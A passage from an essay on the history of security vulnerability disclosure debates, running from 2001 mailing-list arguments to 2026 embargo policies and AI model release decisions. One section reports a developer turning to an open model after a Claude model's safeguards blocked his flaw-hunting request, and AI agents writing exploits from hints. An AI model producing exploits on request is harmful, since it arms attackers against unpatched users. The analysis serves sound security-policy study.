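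Schneier raised the need to verify that a patch works, which Culp had not considered, and wrote that demonstration code is the only way to do it. His claim is too strong for open-source software, where a skilled reader can inspect the change, but a Windows customer with no exploit to test had to take Microsoft's word. Bugtraq's members had some reason to want to check, because in 1994 Woods had judged one of Sun's patches a step backward.

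### Vendors who deny the flaw

Schneier's central argument was about vendors' incentives. He wrote that a vendor can deny a flaw is real if a researcher publishes only a vague warning, and can call it theoretical if the researcher publishes the science without code. He accused Microsoft of doing both until someone demonstrated the flaw with working code.

His example concerned Intel's system for encrypting digital video. Niels Ferguson, a cryptographer, had found a weakness in it but withheld the details because he feared prosecution under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law that restricts the publication of ways around copy protection. Intel called the break "theoretical" and maintained that the system was secure. Buyers then had to decide whom to trust without any evidence. The example shows how a vendor can exploit a researcher's silence, but not that buyers need the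 code, since an independent expert with access to Ferguson's work could also have settled the question.

David LeBlanc, who also worked at Microsoft, defended Culp on November 2. He wrote that a vendor who fixes flaws when people report them is a very different problem from one who acts only when attackers threaten its customers (LeBlanc 2001). He was right, and the argument for publishing is much weaker against the first kind of vendor. But a researcher with a new flaw often can't tell which kind she is dealing with. In 1994, SCO had put off its patches until 8lgm said it would publish. A deadline exposes a slow vendor without burdening a prompt one much, but Culp didn't offer one in his essay or in his interview with Lemos. Schneier noticed that Culp hadn't promised to get bugs fixed quickly if researchers sent them to him.

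### How much Schneier conceded

In his essay, Schneier called full disclosure the only way to motivate vendors, but he accepted several limits on it. He wanted researchers to tell the vendor first, say that they would publish in a few weeks, and then do so. He opposed publishing hard-to-fix flaws in critical systems, such as air traffic control. He also agreed with Culp that distributing easy-to-use exploits was irresponsible and possibly criminal.

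They still disagreed about demonstration code, which Schneier thought researchers should be free to publish, and about what should happen after the vendor's deadline passed. Schneier admitted that his line between demonstrations and attack tools was blurry. The L0pht's password cracker, for example, had begun as a hacker tool, and its makers now sold it to network administrators. When in doubt, he preferred to get information to the people who needed it, even if criminals got it too.

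Code Red suggests that the line was also in the wrong place. hsj's exploit was hard enough to run that professional testers had trouble with it, so by Schneier's standard it looks like demonstration code. The difficulty would have kept most script kiddies from using it, but a worm needs only one author who can make the code work, and then it spreads on its own.

### The 30-day proposals

On November 8, 2001, at the end of a Microsoft conference in California, the company and five security firms announced a coalition to limit disclosure. *Microsoft Reveals Anti-Disclosure Plan* (Poulsen, 2001) identifies Chris Wysopal as its chief architect. Wysopal, known at the L0pht as Weld Pond, had answered Ranum the year before and now worked for the security firm @stake. Christopher Klaus, founder and chief technology officer of another member, Internet Security Systems, backed the plan. In 1994 he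 had credited 8lgm's advisories with getting SCO to release patches.

The coalition's slides, *Toward the Development of Industry Standards for Security Vulnerability Handling*, set a 30-day grace period that began when the public first heard of a flaw and ended early if attackers began to exploit the flaw. During that period, members would try not to reveal details that could help an attacker, but they could still share those details with law enforcement and with groups that had enforceable rules against passing them on.

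Levy called this an "information cartel". He expected the members to keep sharing details with one another, and said limits on what the public knew would make security companies look better to their customers. Maiffret said anyone who refused to do it Microsoft's way would now have a group calling him irresponsible. Both had commercial reasons to object, since Levy's company ran Bugtraq and Maiffret's sold protection based on its own discoveries. But the exception for groups with enforceable rules was wide enough to allow what Levy described.

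Code Red suggests how much the grace period could have achieved. Thirty days from Microsoft's bulletin would have ended on July 18, 2001. The next day, the improved worm spread through machines whose owners had still not installed the patch. The rule would have worked if withholding the details had stopped the worm's author, but if it had only delayed him by a few weeks, he would have found most of the same machines unpatched. Culp's own point that few people install patches therefore counts against a short grace period as well as against publishing exploits. The rule also would not have bound hsj, who published the exploit and belonged to no coalition.

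Wysopal told Poulsen that he wanted standards "equally stringent" for vendors and researchers. The coalition's slides had asked vendors only to act "expeditiously". In February 2002 he and Steve Christey of MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, proposed specific deadlines. *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (Christey and Wysopal, 2002) gave the vendor 7 days to acknowledge a report and asked it to try to fix the flaw within 30 days. If it failed, the person who reported the flaw should work with a coordinator such as CERT to announce it. After the release, the vendor could ask for up to 30 more days before anyone published details useful to attackers.

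| Proposal | Time for the vendor | If there is no patch | Exploit details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culp, October 2001 | No limit | Not addressed | Withheld |
| Coalition slides, November 2001 | No number of days | Not addressed | Withheld for 30 days after public notice, or until attacks begin |
| Schneier, November 2001 | A few weeks | Publish anyway | Demonstration code allowed, easy-to-use exploits not |
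| Christey and Wysopal, February 2002 | 30 days, longer if acting in good faith | Announce through a coordinator | Withheld for up to 30 days after release if the vendor asks |

The draft acknowledged the limits of secrecy more openly than Culp had. Like Maiffret the year before, it warned vendors and customers not to assume that a lack of details would prevent an exploit. Its weak point was the extra time it allowed vendors who acted in good faith, because a vendor could delay publication for a long time by sending regular updates and plausible excuses.

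Christey and Wysopal had submitted the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the internet's technical standards. McWilliams (2002) reported in *Security Bug Disclosure Standard Dead In The Water* that they withdrew it on March 18 after members objected that it did not deal with technical protocols. Christey saw no way to reach consensus on that. Georgi Guninski, a Bulgarian security consultant, complained that vendors could use such a standard to call bug finders irresponsible and draw attention away from their own "buggyware". Christey and Wysopal kept revising the draft outside the task force.

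### Two mailing lists

Some Bugtraq readers thought the list had become too restrictive. On July 9, 2002, Len Rose and John Cartwright started an unmoderated alternative called Full-Disclosure. Eight days later Symantec (2002), a large security company, announced that it was buying SecurityFocus, and Bugtraq with it, for about $75 million. The founders of Full-Disclosure write on their page about the list that the timing was a coincidence, and the order of events supports them, although many people assumed that the sale had prompted the new list.

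Symantec observed a 30-day grace period of its own. Levy and his colleague David Ahmad promised subscribers in a notice, *Administrivia* (aleph1, 2002), that Bugtraq would keep its disclosure policy.

The new list grew quickly and then shrank. The archive of the *Full Disclosure Mailing List* holds 15,130 messages from 2004, its busiest year, and 411 from 2024. Cartwright closed the list in March 2014 because, as Threatpost reported, someone had asked him to delete many old messages. Fyodor (2014), in *Full Disclosure Mailing List*, announced a restart the following week. By mid-November 2025 the list had carried 328 messages that year. It began as a place to publish flaws whether vendors liked it or not, but nine of the 15 most recent messages were Apple's notices of patches for its own products.

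### The argument in 2007

Giving vendors notice was normal practice by January 2007, when Schneier and Ranum argued the question again in paired essays for the magazine *CSO*. Schneier's *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a "Damned Good Idea"* (2007) argued that secrecy rests on two false assumptions: that hackers can't find flaws on their own, and that companies will spend money to fix flaws nobody knows about.

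He explained the second with the economic idea of an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. When intruders use a flaw, the customers suffer most of the damage, while the vendor pays for the patch. A vendor that considers only its own costs will therefore fix too little. Publication embarrasses the vendor, so the vendor bears some of the harm too.

Ranum's companion piece, *The Vulnerability Disclosure Game*, took the other side. LeBlanc answered both men in *Attackers, Vuln Finders and Exploits*, a post on Microsoft's developer blogs. He agreed with Ranum that many people looking for flaws were part of the problem. A finder might spend a few thousand dollars, the vendor tens or hundreds of thousands on the fix, and customers still more on installing it. This is also an externality, which Schneier had left out. But LeBlanc doubted that anyone would be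 noticeably safer if all these finders quit, because criminals found and sold far more flaws than researchers announced.

LeBlanc disputed Schneier's second premise, saying he knew at first hand that Microsoft fixed flaws nobody outside had found, and even code that merely resembled a flaw. The volunteers behind OpenBSD, a free version of Unix, did the same. These examples refute the claim that vendors fix *only* what someone publishes. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if publication stopped, since a company may look for its own flaws because it fears others will publish them first. LeBlanc's own experience also gave Schneier's argument some support, since he had once published a flaw before there was a fix, after the vendor told him that nobody could exploit that type of flaw on Windows.

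On the first premise, LeBlanc accepted that criminals find many flaws, but he called it "hogwash" to conclude that others will soon find a particular flaw because one person has. This is the most important point in the exchange. If two people seldom find the same flaw, publishing it creates most of the danger to customers, and keeping quiet adds little. If they often do, keeping quiet mainly protects intruders who already know about the flaw. Neither Schneier nor LeBlanc gave any figures.

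In *"Faux" Disclosure*, an August 2006 post on Adam Shostack's group blog, Shostack + Friends Blog, a writer called Arthur defended two researchers who had shown an attack on device drivers (programs that control a computer's hardware) without giving the details. Schneier had complained that moving away from full disclosure left vendors with less reason to fix anything. Arthur replied that vendors acted because of the *threat* of full disclosure, and that publishing while a vendor was working promptly on a patch only hurt its users. Iang, a reader, objected that any delay invites negotiation, which the vendor will usually win because it is larger and richer than the researcher.

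Schneier accepted most of Arthur's point in a 2007 essay. He wrote that threatening to publish was almost as good as publishing, and that giving the vendor a head start was a good idea, but only as long as full disclosure remained the threat. SCO's case fits both men's views, since the threat alone was enough to make the company act, but it came from a group that had published full exploits before.

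## How AI writers have used the debate, 2019 to 2026

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that continued any text a user gave it. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it released only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", security researchers' older term for coordinated disclosure.

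The term fits only loosely, because a researcher who keeps a software flaw private is waiting for a vendor to patch it, and GPT-2 had no such vendor. The weakness was readers' tendency to assume that a person wrote any fluent text, which no patch could fix. OpenAI wanted to allow time for discussion. It published a paper on its methods but withheld the weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model. In Bugtraq's terms, this was like describing a technique without releasing the exploit. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, and the full model in November 2019.

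The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching organization fast.ai, took the comparison further in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). He did not want AI researchers to accept "zero-day" releases, which give defenders no time to prepare. He thought it would take another organization at least a couple of months to copy GPT-2. But he put the cost at about $100,000, which would be easy for a government planning a disinformation campaign to pay but too much for a small organization trying to counter one. He ended the piece undecided.

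### The case against delay

Other researchers were more confident about releasing their models, and they used arguments that Bugtraq's members would have recognized. In June 2019 a University of Washington team released Grover, a model that could write and detect fake news. In *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient, Rowan Zellers wrote that the largest version had cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious propagandist could build a bigger one. He added that defenders needed a strong generator to study. Grover could tell its own articles from human ones with 92 to 97 percent accuracy.

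Zellers stopped short of full disclosure, though. His team put the smaller models online and gave the largest to more than 30 research groups after checking each applicant, much as Gorsuch had approved subscribers to Zardoz. Zellers called the arrangement far from ideal, partly because his team had set the rules on its own.

Salesforce released its own model, CTRL, in full. Its chief scientist, Richard Socher, had first criticized OpenAI on the ground that such models were not dangerous, according to *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020). Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* instead accepted that they could do harm and treated this as a reason for release, since researchers needed the tools to guard against misuse, as in "information security research". This argument works only if access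 helps defenders more than attackers, which the comparison with security assumed but did not show.

In *OpenGPT-2*, Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues tried to prove that delaying the release of GPT-2 was futile. Gokaslan and Cohen, master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modeling, reproduced the full model with about $50,000 worth of computing and published the weights. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying.

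The demonstration is good evidence that OpenAI could not have kept GPT-2 to itself for long. But Google had supplied the students' computing, and copying was easy partly because they could adapt Grover's published code. Gokaslan also told Shevlane and Dafoe that security researchers often waited only about a month, while OpenAI was taking several. A month may be enough for a vendor to write a patch, but that is little guide to how long to wait when there is no patch to write.

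### What became of the feared misuse

In November 2019 OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The full model seems to have added little danger beyond that of the next largest version. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the smaller version's. GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing, so the lack of misuse doesn't show that the delay worked.

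Propagandists did use later models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts that promoted a fake think tank, apparently to small audiences. In October 2026 the company reported two more campaigns in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Russian operatives used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. But much of the material from their sham research center seemed to be the honest work of local employees who did not know whom they worked for.

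These cases provide little evidence about whether publishing weights is dangerous, since the operators used a service that OpenAI controls. OpenAI would not see somebody running a downloaded model on a private machine. Spafford's collection of scripts had the same limitation, because it came from clumsy intruders and would probably have missed careful ones.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that AI researchers had adopted conclusions from computer security without checking whether they still held. They proposed asking whether a publication would help attackers or defenders more, and listed the factors that affect the answer. One of their examples was a fraud in which criminals imitated a chief executive by phone using artificial speech.

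Shevlane and Dafoe began with counterfactual possession, meaning knowledge that attackers or defenders would have obtained without the publication. Attackers can find many software flaws themselves or get them from one another, so publishing a flaw may add little to what they know. Publishing a speech generator gives fraudsters more new knowledge, because few of them could invent one. Defenders may not need the publication. Shevlane and Dafoe pointed out that a company such as Facebook employs many AI researchers and could probably work out the relevant methods itself.

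They excluded one common argument, that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. A researcher should instead ask which decision she would want the whole field to make. This stops researchers from using each other as an excuse to publish. The test is less convincing when the field can't bind all its members. OpenAI's policy did not bind the Brown students, just as the 30-day proposals of 2001 would not have bound hsj.

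The effect of publication also depends on who can apply the knowledge. A script kiddie can't use a technical description of a flaw but can run a working exploit, which takes almost no skill. Similarly, a paper on speech synthesis helps only people who can build the system, whereas trained weights also help people who can't afford to train one. Publication therefore matters most to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe called a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it.

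They then asked whether a defense exists. A vendor can often patch a flaw within weeks, and the patch removes it completely. The telephone fraud worked because people recognize each other by voice, a habit too useful to give up. Software might detect artificial speech, but it would have to listen to private calls and would sometimes flag real people. A published detector can also help attackers. When Grover's makers discarded the articles their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect.

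The last factor is how hard it is to spread the defense. A vendor can send a patch to millions of computers automatically, and a website's owner can fix it for every visitor at once. Nobody can change how people answer the telephone in the same way. A company could require staff to call back on a known number before sending money, which takes little effort, but every company would have to adopt the rule separately.

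Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do security more harm than good in a significant share of cases, and would do so more often than publishing software flaws. They left out the other benefits of open science, which could still justify publication. They also made software flaws sound easier to fix than they have been. Code Red spread a month after a patch came out for the flaw it exploited. Automatic updates have since shortened the delay in installing patches, but the difference between patching computers and changing people's habits is still one of degree.

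None of these writers discussed Culp or Schneier by name. OpenAI referred to "active debates" in biotechnology and cybersecurity. Howard and Salesforce referred to the security field's general practice, and Zellers to its habit of studying possible attacks. Shevlane and Dafoe, who examined the borrowing most closely, cited the legal scholar Peter Swire's 2004 model of when disclosure helps security. These writers took up the general argument, but not Schneier's distinction between demonstrations and attack tools or Culp's evidence from the worms.

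### Open weights and flaw-finding

In 2019 the best argument for open weights was that withholding them takes tools away from the weaker defenders first. Shevlane and Dafoe answered that we should count all the possible wrongdoers, including the many who lack a government's money and skill. Their reply is strong for fake text and voices but weaker for models that find software flaws, because a defender who finds a flaw can patch it.

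*Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes how Anil Madhavapeddy handled a private report in August 2026 of a flaw in cohttp, a web library for the OCaml programming language. He asked Anthropic's Claude Fable to look for related mistakes, but its safeguards blocked the request because he was not in the company's restricted access program. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model, found several. It would have been just as useful to an attacker. One of his AI agents wrote an exploit in under a minute, while getting others to review a fix normally takes days.

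The program he lacked access to was Project Glasswing. In April 2026 Anthropic had limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations that would use it to secure their software, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability.

Glasswing is somewhat like the closed groups Levy attacked in 2001, though its members share a tool instead of a list of flaws, and Anthropic can cut off a member who misuses it. Levy's worry about who gets left out still applies. Madhavapeddy gave lack of access as one reason the people who maintain open-source projects were falling behind. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) lists programs that partly address this problem, including free scans for critical open-source projects and looser safeguards for approved security workers.

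Glasswing's members also had a head start of only about two months, less than many vendors used to get for a single flaw. On June 9 Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general release with safeguards (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*).

### Whether embargoes still work

In security work, an embargo is the period in which everyone who knows of a flaw keeps it private. By spring 2026, maintainers were receiving so many AI-generated reports that some doubted embargoes were useful. On April 28, Jeremy Stanley told an open-source security mailing list that he was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find any flaw an AI had found. LeBlanc and Schneier had disagreed in 2007, without citing figures, about how easily others could find a flaw that someone had already found.

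Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that whether others can find the same flaw depends on how it was found. Anyone can probably find a flaw that a small model finds on a desktop computer, but they may not be able to find one that cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars. Dahlman added that dropping embargoes would not reduce the work and would interrupt maintainers more often. When the thread resumed in May, ROI AI (2026), posting from a sales address, objected that public reports put maintainers under time pressure and help attackers. Jacob Bachmeyer answered that secrecy has drawbacks that can delay the patch, and that it doesn't help if a criminal runs the same tool. ROI AI accepted that secrecy had drawbacks but still called public reports careless.

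Filippo Valsorda went further in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026). He used to lead security for the Go programming language, and had taught colleagues that they owed researchers a prompt answer in return for rare insight and confidentiality. He now thought neither was worth much, since maintainers and attackers could all run the same models. The hard part was telling which of the models' findings were real, and he suspected that attackers had the same trouble. If so, a public report that confirms a flaw still saves attackers effort, which is a reason to keep some embargoes.

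The time from patch to exploit has also changed. In 2001 hsj's exploit for the IIS flaw was dated three days after Microsoft's patch. Madhavapeddy posted his proposed fix publicly, and within about ten minutes his web server was receiving probes for that type of flaw. Servers get many such probes anyway, so the timing suggests a link but doesn't prove one. He also cited two flaws that attackers tried to exploit 9 and 20 hours after the advisories.

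His most striking figure is the average time from patch to exploitation, which has fallen from about 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to minus seven, meaning that attacks now start, on average, a week before the patch. This average covers only exploited flaws, just as Culp's sample covered only worms that had spread, so it doesn't describe the typical flaw. A few flaws that attackers used in secret for months before a patch could pull the average below zero.

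Attackers also need less skill now. Ranum's script kiddies had to wait for somebody to write them an exploit, but an AI agent can now write one from a hint. On September 10, Schneier (2026) wrote in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* that "a mere rumor of an exploit" was enough for an agent to find it. The rest of his post quoted Madhavapeddy and the programmer Simon Willison, and he did not say what this meant for his own case for disclosure.

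If a rumor is enough for attackers to find a flaw, a vague warning of the kind Culp wanted helps them nearly as much as a full description, so partial disclosure protects less than it did. But this is not an argument against complete secrecy before the patch. Madhavapeddy cited a study in which a GPT-4 agent exploited 87 percent of 15 flaws when it had their descriptions and 7 percent when it did not. Those results are two years old, and newer models need less help, but they show that secrecy helped. Only rediscovery counts against complete secrecy, because attackers who find a flaw themselves need no hint.

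Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" is shrinking, because publication helps attackers less as more of them can find flaws for themselves.

### Shorter deadlines

In November 2026, two organizations that report many flaws changed their rules. Since 2021, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, had given vendors up to 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 to install the patch. On November 13, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team would now publish each flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists. The limit falls to 60 days on February 2, 2027, and to 30 on January 3, 2028.

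Natalie Silvanovich gave versions of the three changes above as her reasons. She said that several people were now more likely to find the same flaw, and that attackers could work out the details from a patch almost immediately, so the extra 30 days gave users a false sense of secrecy. Her team was also finding several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and could no longer negotiate over each one.

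Three days later Anthropic cut its limit from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest, starting with reports made on January 1, 2027. It said it was seeing more rediscovery, but gave no rate. It will still hold back full technical details for 30 days after a patch, down from 45, so it puts more trust in that delay than Project Zero does. Anthropic also admitted that some serious flaws had gone unpublished past its old deadline, and gave their maintainers 30 more days. If deadlines aren't enforced, vendors are less likely to respond to them as SCO did to 8lgm's threat.

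The invented flaw from the discussion of the window of exposure shows why a shorter embargo may be better than none. Immediate publication led to 1,200 break-ins before the patch. Suppose that rediscovery raises secret break-ins from 5 a day to 20. A vendor that takes all of a 90-day embargo to write the patch allows 1,800 break-ins, more than immediate publication. One that finishes in 30 days allows 600. But if the vendor misses a 30-day deadline and the patch is still 20 days away, the total is again 1,800. The 30-day embargo is better on average than immediate publication only if the vendor has more than an even chance of meeting the deadline.

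Vendors raised this problem with Project Zero. They said a sudden cut to the deadline would expose users to unpatched flaws and might lead some companies to stop trying to meet it. They also warned that engineers would fix Project Zero's reports ahead of worse flaws reported by other people, as Klaus had heard from vendors' staff in 1994. In response, Project Zero chose to shorten the deadline gradually.

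The new policies differ on minor flaws. Anthropic allows more time for them, and Project Zero ignores severity because it doesn't affect whether attackers will find a flaw. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, now ask people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public from the start. In *Dear Open Source Developers*, Josh Bressers (2026) defended them by pointing out that volunteers working under an embargo can't use their public code repository, run their usual automatic tests or ask outsiders to review the fix. These restrictions are about as burdensome for a trivial flaw as for a grave one, but keeping a trivial flaw secret might prevent much less harm. That makes curl's rule the easiest of the three to defend for small projects, though Bressers called his own forecast of its effects speculation.

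### The case for coordination

Red Hat, which sells and supports open-source software, wants to keep the older process of responsible disclosure. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that despite the speed of AI, disclosure still needs a process run by people who trust each other. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del "Vulnpocalypse"* (2026) makes the same case in more detail. People in different organizations still have to confirm each finding, judge its effect, write a reliable fix and tell operators what to do.

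One case that autumn showed how hard coordination can be. On October 21 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, released emergency patches for two critical flaws that researchers had found with AI. Bressers called it a "dumpster fire of a week". Katie Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, compared the episode to the flaw Dan Kaminsky found in the internet's naming system in 2008, which also required many vendors to coordinate their patches. She expects many more such cases as AI tools examine the same shared code.

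In November a security company published details of another serious flaw about six hours early, before the vendor had released its patch. Space Rogue, a former member of the L0pht, responded furiously in *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn't Security Research. It's Marketing Bullshit* (2026). He wrote that his employer had used less than a day's notice to build protections for its customers. So even a very short embargo can be useful if everyone keeps to it, though Levy had doubted in 2001 that large groups would.

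Vincent Danen of Red Hat drew a different lesson in CX Today's *Anthropic Exposes the Enterprise Patch Gap as Exploitation Hits "Minus Seven Days"*. He said that if attacks come a week before the patch, "that patch almost doesn't matter", and users depend on whatever else slows an intruder down. Schneier made much the same argument in 2000. Red Hat has products to sell, as Schneier's company did then, but the advice holds whether or not anyone publishes the flaw.
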